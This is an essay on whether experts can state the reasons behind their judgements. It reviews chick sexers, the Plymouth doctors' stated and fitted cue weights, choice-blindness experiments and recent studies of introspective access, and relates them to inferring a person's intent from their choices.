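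The study counts against any general claim that nobody can state what experts see. But Carlson needed help to supply the rule. He knew where to look, and two vision scientists put the rule into words, though some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Similarly, the editor's assistant might notice that every backward story she accepted had clear scenes, and offer her that as a rule, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

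Researchers did much the same for the nurses who spotted infections in newborns. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses could not explain their method when asked about it in general, but interviewers drew out a range of cues by taking them back through particular incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme.

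### When to trust an expert's intuition

None of this helps if the expert's hunches are poor. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both examined whether hunches are reliable, Kahneman after a career studying errors of intuition and Klein after one studying its successes. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

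On that account, skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants give warning signs, and fire commanders and nurses see many cases. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and the experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler likewise describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions.

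Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A model fitted to his hunches would have predicted typhoid well, and a hospital that judged the model by outcomes might have trusted it.

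An expert's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions hold, because skilled and mistaken intuitions can feel the same. Skill at one part of a job also does not guarantee skill at the rest. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting fraud.

The editor's sense of what learners will finish deserves some trust, though less than an experienced nurse's sense that a baby is ill. Learners' reading habits probably have some regularity, and she learns from surveys which stories people abandoned. But because she edits a quarterly, she gets only four rounds of results a year, and she never finds out how readers would have responded to the 336 stories she turned down.

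### Skill at what?

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only once someone has decided what counts as success. Suppose the editor can tell within a page whether learners will finish a story. She could use that ability to choose stories they will finish, or to find ones that will stretch them. Her skill would be the same either way, so the assistant can't infer her aim from evidence of that skill.

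People can also act skilfully against their own aims. Ryle admits that he often persuades himself to smoke less while he is filling and lighting his pipe. He no doubt lights it skilfully, but someone trying to carry out his wishes should not take that as a reason to buy him more tobacco. The editor's tacit knowledge gives the assistant a reason to look for information in her choices, but not every choice necessarily expresses her intent, because some may be lapses or favours to friends.

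Some chick sexers reportedly had a habit of this sort. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer lost money on average on any bird he was less than about 97 per cent sure of. When a chick was ambiguous, colleagues might examine it too, or cut it open to settle a disagreement. But Biederman and Shiffrar also heard of sexers who hid possible mistakes by calling doubtful chicks male, presumably because nobody would keep a supposed cockerel long enough to see it lay an egg. A model fitted to their decisions would learn this habit along with the ability to recognise the swelling, though the hatchery wanted only the ability. A sexer might struggle to describe what he saw in the swelling, but he could explain in a sentence why he called doubtful birds male.

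## Studies that compare experts' stated weights with weights fitted to their decisions

Since about 1960, psychologists have asked experts how much weight they give each piece of information when making a decision, and compared the answers with weights fitted to the same experts' decisions. For example, a family doctor deciding whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug might consider a dozen facts about the patient. She could list them unaided, but would find it harder to say how much each one affects what she prescribes.

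### How judgement analysis works

In judgement analysis, psychologists fit a regression to an expert's ratings of written cases. A doctor, for example, might rate how likely she would be to prescribe in each case, from 0 to 100 per cent. The cues in the cases, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, have to vary independently. If every diabetic patient in the set also had high blood pressure, nobody could tell which of the two had influenced the doctor.

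A fitted weight per year of age and one per unit of cholesterol are in different units, so researchers convert each raw weight, b, into a standardised one, β:

β = b × (standard deviation of the cue ÷ standard deviation of the ratings).

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose a doctor's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. If cholesterol has a standardised weight of 0.38, a patient whose cholesterol is one standard deviation higher gets a rating about 9.5 points higher. With a weight of 0.06, the difference would be 1.5 points.

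After the last case, the researchers ask the doctor for her stated weights, often by having her divide 100 points among the cues. They can correlate her numbers with the fitted weights. They can also put her numbers into a formula of their own, which is then a rule-derived model, and see how much of the variation in her ratings it explains. (In the full version of the method, the lens model, they also compare her ratings with the truth about the patients.)

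The two sets of weights usually differ. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes a study of 89 rheumatologists in which fitted formulas explained 73 per cent of the variation in the doctors' judgements, while the doctors' stated weights explained only about 40 per cent. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reports that for 49 of the 89, the stated weights predicted the doctor's judgements less well than a formula that weighted every cue equally.

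Such gaps can hide disagreements between colleagues. Kirwan and colleagues give the example of two doctors who diagnosed ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. The doctors' stated rules predicted that they would agree on 80 per cent of cases, but the formulas fitted to their diagnoses predicted 58 per cent.

Noise in doctors' judgements can't explain all of the difference between their stated and fitted weights. When seven physicians judged the same written cases a year apart, the two sets of judgements had a correlation of 0.70, only a little below the 0.76 between duplicate cases judged on one occasion. The physicians were following fairly stable policies, and in studies of this kind the policies doctors follow often differ from the ones they describe.

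### Thirty-five doctors in Plymouth

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, compared doctors' stated weights with their fitted weights for each cue. They call the fitted weights a doctor's "tacit policy", whether or not the weights reflect any skill. In 1993 they recruited 35 general practitioners in and around Plymouth, about a quarter of those they had written to. Using a portable computer, each doctor read descriptions of about 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and clicked on a line to show how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug.

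The screen listed 13 cues for every patient. Besides the cholesterol level, they included other risk factors for heart disease, such as diabetes, smoking and family history. Others were the patient's occupation, personality and attitude to treatment, which ranged from opposed to requesting the drug. According to the instructions, each patient had already received the usual advice about diet and smoking, and the doctors had to decide without referring anyone to a consultant.

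Afterwards, an interviewer went through the cues with each doctor. For each cue, she described the two ends of its range, asked which end would make the doctor more likely to prescribe, and asked the doctor to rate from 0 to 10 how much the cue had influenced the decisions. The researchers obtained usable ratings of the cases from 33 doctors and interviews from 34.

| Cue | Doctors who said it made them likelier to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors with a significant positive fitted weight (of 33) | Median stated weight | Mean fitted weight |
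|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |

A weight is significant if it is far enough from zero that chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. Thirty-one doctors said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but the weight fitted to their ratings was significant for only seven. The result for hypertension was no better. Diabetes had the same median stated weight as family history, but its fitted weight was significant for 20 doctors.

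When Evans and colleagues plotted every stated weight against its fitted weight, the points formed a triangle. If a doctor said a cue had made no difference, it usually hadn't, but a cue that a doctor said mattered a great deal might have had a large effect or none. People outside medicine also overstate their use of cues. In a 1970 study that Harries cites, students assessed nations from four cues, and 98 per cent said they had used all four, though only 26 per cent had.

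Someone trying to reproduce an expert's judgement can therefore trust "I ignore that" more than "I take that into account". But the cues the doctors said they ignored were ones they had just seen on a screen 130 times. The triangle can't rule out influences that the researchers left out, such as a patient's accent, because a regression can't detect their effect and a biased doctor may not think to mention them.

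The doctors also differed widely in their ratings of the same patients, with agreement of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Better self-insight would not have removed all the disagreement, because their stated policies also conflicted, most sharply over smokers.

### Why some doctors held back from smokers

Nineteen doctors in Plymouth said that they were less likely to prescribe to a smoker, and eleven said that they were more likely to. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which would be a medical reason to treat smokers more readily. Regressions on the doctors' decisions found a significant negative weight for smoking in eleven cases and a positive one in only three.

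Some of the doctors who were less likely to treat smokers said that smoking was so much more dangerous than cholesterol that treating the cholesterol would waste money and effort. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient changed his behaviour, or asked, in effect, why they should help someone who would not help himself. Evans and colleagues suspected a moral element, partly because these doctors also tended to be less likely to treat overweight patients (the weights for the two factors had a correlation of 0.33). An overweight patient might at least lower his cholesterol by losing weight, whereas giving up smoking would not directly lower it.

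A later experiment by Harries helps to separate doctors' judgements of risk from their decisions to treat. Thirty-six doctors rated the heart-disease risk of 100 imaginary patients and their own likelihood of prescribing. They prescribed only to patients they rated as high risk, but some refused the drug to patients in this group because the patients smoked. These doctors' stated rationale matched their choices, so a critic who thinks it unfair to refuse smokers the drug has to argue against the policy itself.

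Stated reasons can still mislead. A doctor who says that treatment would be futile may really want to punish the patient, and both motives produce the same negative weight. To tell these motives apart, a critic could ask whether the doctor also refuses treatment to other patients who would benefit as little.

### Can people recognise their own weights?

Hardly anyone outside research divides 100 points among symptoms, so experts may know how they weigh cues but be unable to express it in numbers. Cook and Stewart tested this in 1975 by asking for weights in seven ways, including paired comparisons and estimates of how many decisions out of 50 each cue had influenced. Harries reports that the method made little difference. The number of cues mattered more. With three cues, stated weights explained 72 to 76 per cent of the variation in decisions, close to the 79 to 83 per cent for fitted weights.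 With seven cues, stated weights explained only 49 to 58 per cent, against 67 to 76 per cent for fitted weights.

In a study published in 1989, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty asked eleven students to pick out the formula fitted to their own judgements from among those of several other people, and seven succeeded. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) reports a second study, in which 35 of 77 students recognised their own. These results suggest that people may know something about their own policies that they can't express by dividing up points.

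But the students had a clue to which formula was theirs. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, points out that the researchers replaced every non-significant weight with a zero before showing the formulas, and most of the students said they had searched by looking at the zeros. A student who remembered ignoring a prospective room-mate's taste in music could therefore find her formula without knowing how she had weighed anything else. This fits the Plymouth triangle, where people were most reliable about the cues they had not used.

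Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, gave a similar test to 32 general practitioners. About ten months after judging the cases, the doctors looked at bar charts of their own and other doctors' policies. They recognised their own stated weights no better than the weights fitted to their decisions. If the stated weights had expressed a settled view of how they practised, one might expect the doctors to recognise them more easily.

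In a second experiment, 30 doctors saw only the facts they asked to see about each patient. The facts they looked up most often resembled the ones they had rated as important, but not the ones that had affected their decisions. A doctor might regularly check the family history, remember doing so, and say that it mattered, though it barely affected her decisions. Harries, Evans and Dennis conclude that the doctors may know how much attention they give each piece of information. Harries also suggests that the doctors may have an ideal of good practice that guides both what they look up and what they say.

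Even a careful doctor would find it hard to learn her fitted weights by watching herself. To know how much family history affects her decisions, she would have to notice a correlation across dozens of patients who also differ in twelve other ways. According to research that Harries reviews, people tend to miss correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 even in simpler data, and to describe correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 as small.

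### What a regression can miss

The count of seven doctors out of 33 depends on a significance test, and Beckstead argues that researchers misuse such tests when they treat a non-significant cue as unused. The test can miss a real effect if the expert has judged too few cases. In his worked example, a judge rates 30 cases with six cues, and one cue has a standardised weight of 0.295. This weight is not significant, but a test on 30 cases would miss a real effect this large 58 per cent of the time. With ten more cases of the same kind, the cue would probably have counted as used.

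Beckstead found the same problem in a well-known study of seven livestock judges who rated breeding pigs. The researchers concluded that the judges used an average of about ten of the eleven cues when rating 128 written descriptions, but only 0.9 when making 16 judgements from photographs. Yet many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgements of the photographs than to those of the descriptions. The judges appeared to use fewer cues with the photographs largely because 16 judgements were too few to detect the cues they were using.

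The Plymouth study was much larger, but it could still miss small weights. When cues are uncorrelated, the standard error of a standardised weight is roughly

√[(1 − R²) ÷ (m − k − 1)],

where R² is the share of variation that the whole formula explains, m the number of cases and k the number of cues. If a formula explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, the standard error with 130 cases and 13 cues would be about 0.066, and a weight would have to reach about 0.13 to count as significant. A doctor who really gave hypertension a weight of 0.06 would pass the test only about one time in seven. More than seven of the 33 doctors may therefore have taken some account of it.

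The sizes of the weights support much the same conclusion without a significance test. The doctors' median rating for hypertension was two-thirds of their median for cholesterol, but its mean fitted weight was only about a sixth of cholesterol's. The comparison is rough because a 6 on the doctors' scale may not mean two-thirds of a 9. Beckstead recommends judging a model by how well it predicts new decisions, and fitted weights also do better by that measure. Kirwan and colleagues report that models fitted to rheumatologists' earlier judgements explained 88 per cent of the variation on a new set of patients, whereas the policies the doctors described explained 34 per cent. The power objection makes it unsafe to say that most doctors ignored hypertension, but they probably gave it far less weight than they claimed.

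Another objection is that experts may not add up cues. Suppose a doctor raises her rating by 20 points for hypertension, but only when the patient's cholesterol is in the top quarter of the range. A linear formula would record the average effect over all patients, five points, so she would seem to exaggerate when she called hypertension important. Psychologists call judgement configural when the effect of one cue depends on another.

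Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in financial reports. He used analysis of variance, which can measure the effects of factors in combination as well as singly, and found that both brokers relied substantially on combinations of factors (configural judgement). Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, ran another experiment on how people use information about investments, but presented it as an illustration of method because its sample and cases were limited. Neither study justifies a general claim about how well brokers understand their own judgements.

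If experts have self-insight that linear formulas miss, rules they state in a more flexible form should predict their decisions better. In the studies Harries reviews, researchers collected such rules through interviews and by having experts think aloud, but the rules predicted decisions less well than a fitted linear formula did. She also tested whether linear modelling had produced the pattern among the doctors she studied and concluded that it had not.

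Written cases may be too artificial, because the doctor can't see how ill the patient looks and a mistake harms nobody. Kirwan and colleagues describe a direct check in which rheumatologists judged patients in clinic and then, some weeks later, judged the same findings on paper. The two sets of judgements typically had a correlation of 0.9. Agreement was lower for ear infections. In a study of 98 family doctors, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the tests the doctors actually ordered.

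These checks support the use of written cases copied from real patients. They give less support to the Plymouth cases, because a computer combined the cues at random to keep them independent. The doctors also reviewed 130 patients in one session, with 13 facts about each on the screen. In an ordinary consultation, a doctor might think about little else after a patient mentions that his father died of a heart attack at 45.

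The mismatch might also come from the interview. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes research on self-insight as comparing two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and the other by asking the person. If the results differ, either attempt may be inaccurate. A doctor asked how much family history affected her prescribing may instead answer a related question, such as how much it affects a patient's risk.

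Those questions can have different answers even when doctors understand how they make their judgements. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, general practitioners in Ireland gave more weight to pain and mobility when judging the severity of a patient's back trouble, and more weight to motivation when judging the risk of future disability. A single number for the importance of pain would be wrong for at least one of the two judgements. The Plymouth interviewer made this error less likely by asking about the task the doctors had just finished, but she couldn't prevent them from answering from what they had learned about heart disease.

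### An intention too complex to carry out

Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew the risk factors were relevant but could not combine so many of them intuitively. If so, a doctor whose ratings barely change with family history meant to count it but failed, and her ratings do not reveal an intention to disregard it. Anscombe's shopper fails in the same way if he comes home without the butter because his list was too long to remember.

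Limited capacity would then be a separate reason why stated and fitted weights diverge. It differs from noise because the expert may neglect the same cue in case after case, and from bias because no unwelcome influence is involved. The neglect isn't tacit skill, because it doesn't serve the expert's aim, and she would be unlikely to defend it as an exception she forgot to mention.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Harries found that doctors were influenced by about four of the 12 or 13 cues on average, both when judging a patient's risk and when deciding on treatment. (The count of four again relies on significance tests, so the true number may be higher.) A doctor might leave a risk factor out of a prescribing decision as a matter of policy, but she has no such reason to leave it out when she is only judging the risk. The doctors' searches also support the explanation. Looking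 up a patient's family history is itself a choice, and a doctor who didn't intend to use the information would have little reason to ask for it.

The livestock judges seem to have used about ten cues when the test was large enough to detect them, which is hard to explain if experts can use only four. Judging pigs may be easier than judging cardiac risk, or the livestock judges may have had more practice at combining cues. Nobody in Plymouth tested the capacity explanation directly. Researchers could do so by showing the same doctors only four cues, including family history. If the doctors then gave family history the weight they claimed, the length of the original list was probably the obstacle. If they still ignored it, their stated weights would look more like textbook knowledge than a description of what they were trying to do.

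A limit on how many cues a doctor can use, even if real, would not explain why doctors use some cues rather than others. In the Plymouth study, the patient's attitude to treatment had the second-largest mean weight, after cholesterol, although the doctors' median rating placed it below family history. Perhaps the doctors cared more about patients' wishes than they realised. Or perhaps "requesting treatment" was just easy to notice, in which case its weight is weak evidence of what they valued.

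The interview is weaker evidence of a commitment than it might seem. The interviewer asked how much each cue had influenced past decisions, so the answers were reports of what doctors had done, and many were probably inaccurate. We have to infer that a doctor intends to count family history from her knowing that it matters and wanting to prevent heart attacks. If she accepted help in counting it, that would confirm the inference. Most of the doctors said that they had no written protocol for treating raised cholesterol or did not follow the one they had. A doctor without a protocol may simply have lacked the means to do what she intended, but ignoring a usable one gives some reason to doubt how firm her intention is.

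Anyone trying to carry out these doctors' intent could reasonably rely on what they say to identify the relevant risk factors. Their stated weights are a poor guide to how much each factor should count, and their fitted weights may reproduce the neglect. Medical research can supply better weights for judging risk than either, and Evans and colleagues recommend clear guidelines backed by aids for assessing risk. Such an aid would probably give the doctor what she wanted for the patient whose father died at 45. But if it also recommended the drug for every high-risk smoker, it would contradict the decisions of doctors who had recognised the danger and deliberately withheld treatment.

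## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

A regression on a doctor's ratings can detect only the influences that researchers thought to list. Experimenters can instead introduce an influence themselves, vary it at random and see whether people's choices change. If the choices change, the experimenters know one cause and can ask people whether they noticed it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

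In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The two psychologists had been trying to test the effect of smell and found the effect of position by accident.

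Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause one like it, not by remembering how they made it. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only have asked herself why anyone enjoys parties, and then checked that the people she most disliked weren't there. On this theory, people give the right reason when the real cause is also the obvious one, and a stranger who knows the same culture should explain the choice just as accurately. Polanyi had said that people know more than they can put into words, and Nisbett and Wilson added that people sometimes also claim knowledge they can't have.

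In their other experiments, people overlooked influences that had affected them and reported influences that had not. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cues doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent, but the students hardly ever gave the word pairs as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Other students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Among those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86 per cent said the description had added to the emotional impact, but students who read a version without it were just as moved.

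In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, mannerisms and looks, which were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when the reverse was true. An editor who resents an author could make the same mistake and sincerely blame the author's dialogue.

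Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to misjudge what had influenced them. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. They said the studies don't show that people could never be accurate about what influenced them.

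Nisbett and Nancy Bellows also tested the theory more directly. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the facts' true effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders again did about as well.

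Those correlations are less decisive than they look. Each compares group averages for only five facts, so it would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Readers with a fair but imperfect idea of what had swayed them could easily have produced a correlation of 0.14. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reports that later experiments also found people better than observers at explaining their own behaviour.

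### Reasons for a face they had not chosen

The stocking experiment can't identify any particular shopper who was wrong about why she chose, because about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the pair on the right even if position had made no difference. A group at Lund University in Sweden borrowed a trick from card magic to catch individuals in this error.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had turned down.

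People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent). Even counting people who later claimed in an interview to have noticed something, the researchers put the total at no more than 26 per cent. Swaps were no easier to spot when the two faces were very different. People with unlimited time to look noticed more often but still missed most of the swaps.

They then explained choices they had not made. Three raters, who did not know which explanations were which, found these as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. But others still gave at least some of their real reasons, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding.

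Johansson told a digest published by the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the switch but were too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating. The group called the effect choice blindness, and it has held up well in later work. Members of the group let supermarket shoppers taste pairs of jams and smell pairs of teas, then switched the samples. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. A team at Tilburg University produced the effect in a video game. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applied the method to investments and pensions, reports that many participants miss the switch even when researchers allow for attention, engagement and social pressure.

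The effect's implications for intent are less clear. Few people care which of two strangers' photographs they pointed to, and someone who has forgotten her choice may still have had a reason when she made it. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical view that ordinary explanations are mostly invented too, but their data do not establish it. The experiment is still a practical warning for the editor's assistant. If a clerk files a rejected story among the acceptances and the assistant asks the editor a year later why she took it, she may well give reasons for a choice she never made. He would learn more from notes she made on the day she decided.

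### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking for reasons can also change what a person prefers. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before giving their ratings. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, the ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

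Wilson and Schooler think that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words. A student who can describe a jam's chunkiness but not its flavour may start to judge it by chunkiness. Her rating will then match her reasons, but both will have moved away from her first reaction.

Newell and Shanks criticize the procedure because most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, and so had to rely on memory. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after each taste and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few students to settle anything.

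Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam study. The closest support comes from the same article, in which 243 students chose among university courses. According to the summary in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* (2009), students who simply chose were more likely to sign up for highly rated courses than those who had to examine their reactions. Later evidence has not supported the bolder claim that distraction leads to better complex decisions than careful thought. In an early study, 60 per cent of people picked the best of four cars after solving anagrams, against 25 per cent after deliberating, but a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction. That result does not count directly against the jam study, which tested the effect of writing down reasons.

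If the effect is real, anyone who builds one model of an expert from stated rules and another from choices should collect the choices first. An editor who has just written a page about word counts may judge the next ten stories by their length. The effect cannot explain the gap between what the Plymouth doctors said and what they did, though, because they rated the patients before anyone asked about weights. Experts may also be less prone to the effect. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) say that listing reasons is particularly likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject. They add that a change is not necessarily harmful, since the new attitude might be better informed.

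### Which verbal reports to trust

In "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon held that people can report what they are attending to while it stays in short-term memory. Reports are therefore most reliable when people think aloud during a task, or describe a brief task immediately afterwards. People who simply voice their thoughts may work more slowly but otherwise think much as they would in silence. Asking them to explain themselves can change what they do, because they have to look for information they would not otherwise have considered. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they can only infer an answer.

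By these standards, "How much does length matter to you?" is a poor question for the editor, because she must generalise over hundreds of stories to answer it. The assistant would do better to write down what she mutters as she reads. A remark such as "too long, but I want to know what the sister did" is good evidence of what was on her mind. But it may be incomplete, because when an expert recognises a situation at a glance, she may be aware only of the result. For example, a nurse thinking aloud might say "this baby looks wrong" and have nothing to add.

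Newell and Shanks build on this work to set four criteria for any test of whether people know what influenced them. The test should be reliable, meaning that embarrassment or a wish to please the researcher does not affect the answers. It should be relevant, covering information people actually used. It should be immediate, to limit forgetting, and sensitive, meaning that people have the same cues when they report as they had when they chose.

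Newell and Shanks argue that the question about the stockings isn't relevant to how people chose. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair unless it seemed worse. If the stockings were identical, she would choose the pair on the far right. Position would have affected only the order in which she looked. Her rule was about quality, so she would be correct to say that she chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision process for the process itself.

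This account of the shoppers is plausible, but the interviewers never asked whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Even if a shopper did, and described her rule accurately, she was wrong that the fourth pair was better, because the order misled her. That is a reason for someone trying to act on her intent to trust her statement over her choice. If all its past examples were identical pairs, a model fitted to her choices would pick whatever pair lay on the right, even one with a hole in it, while an assistant following her stated rule would inspect the stockings.

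Newell and Shanks have since extended their criticism to research on the unconscious in general. In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of their book *Open Minded* (2023), Dewey says they argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influence fails to replicate.

### Watching people learn to use cues

Established experts learned their cues long ago, so some psychologists teach people a new judgement in the laboratory and test what they know about it. Jonathan Evans, who had led the Plymouth study, and his colleagues had people predict whether fictional candidates would suit a job from their scores on several ability tests, some of which were irrelevant. The participants made 80 to 100 predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, though the researchers added random error to this feedback to make it more like experience. The participants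 then made 40 predictions without feedback, and afterwards rated the relevance of each test from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, changing the number of tests, or making high scores on some of them count against a candidate, strongly affected how accurately people predicted but had no effect on how accurately they rated the tests. Their ratings reliably separated the relevant tests from the irrelevant ones in only one of three tasks. The researchers concluded that people had learned largely without awareness. But Newell and Shanks point out that each person did three tasks in a session, all with tests labelled A to F, and rated the tests only at the end of each task. Someone who had to remember whether test C mattered for this job or the last one could easily rate it inaccurately even if she had used it sensibly.

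In 2006, David Lagnado and colleagues removed the delay by asking people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue. From fairly early in training, these answers agreed closely with weights fitted to the predictions. Answering did not change how accurately people predicted. When Maarten Speekenbrink and Shanks varied the predictive value of the cues during the task, people changed which cues they used and reported the change correctly.

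So at least some apparent failures of self-knowledge come from asking people too late. Delay doesn't explain all of them, because the Plymouth doctors answered straight after judging their patients. But they had to sum up about 130 judgements in a single number for each cue, while Lagnado's participants described one prediction at a time.

### Renting homes and choosing films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, also asked participants to sum up a long series of decisions with one number per cue, and these participants did it much better than the doctors. Each person made 100 choices between two options, either homes to rent or films to watch. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute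 and what method they had used to decide.

Five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each observer saw all of one chooser's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. If people know about their choices only by watching what they do, or from general ideas about how people choose, observers should be as accurate as the choosers.

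| Correlation of reported with fitted weights (mean) | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting on their own choices | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same people as in the first row, on their three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

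Observers did fairly well with homes, so people could have worked out a good deal about themselves just by noticing what they picked. But the people choosing knew more than the observers did, most clearly with films, where their reports explained five times as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports did. The Plymouth doctors were reliable mainly about cues they had ignored, but the third row shows that the renters could also say how much the attributes they had used most had mattered to them.

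Morris and colleagues attribute part of the difference from older results to how researchers fitted the weights. Older studies fitted a linear model to everyone, but that model fitted best for only about 40 per cent of people in the new studies. The others seemed to use heuristics, such as deciding on one attribute alone or counting how many attributes favour each option.

Suppose a renter cares equally about size, quiet and the kitchen, and takes whichever home is better on two of the three. One home is slightly larger and slightly quieter, while the other has a far better kitchen. She takes the first. Under a linear model, her choice suggests that she hardly cares about kitchens, because two small advantages outweighed a large one. If she says she values all three equally, a researcher using this model could score her as lacking self-insight, even though she described her rule correctly.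 Morris and colleagues avoided this error by fitting several decision methods to each person's choices and taking weights from those that fitted best.

The method also makes it easier for people with very simple rules to score well. About half of those who chose homes used a single attribute, and anyone who named it correctly could score a perfect 1.0. Leaving these people out lowers the averages only a little, as the table shows, so they don't account for the result. But the heuristics may not explain all of the improvement either, because the new studies differed from the old ones in other ways. For example, the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, an instruction experts seldom get in their daily work.

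People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people believed they had. An expert who is confident that she knows why she chose may therefore be no more accurate about her reasons than one who is unsure.

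The results surprised other specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

### From shoppers to experts

Nearly all these participants were members of the public or students. The shoppers made one choice, between goods that did not differ, and the jam tasters had probably never compared five strawberry jams before. Morris's renters had more practice by the end of 100 choices, but they were still choosing by their own tastes. A renter who is asked how much a large kitchen mattered to her has no textbook answer to confuse with her own, whereas a doctor or a stockbroker may have one. That could be one reason why stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34 among 13 stockbrokers in a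 study that Newell and Shanks cite, though the researchers also assumed the linear model.

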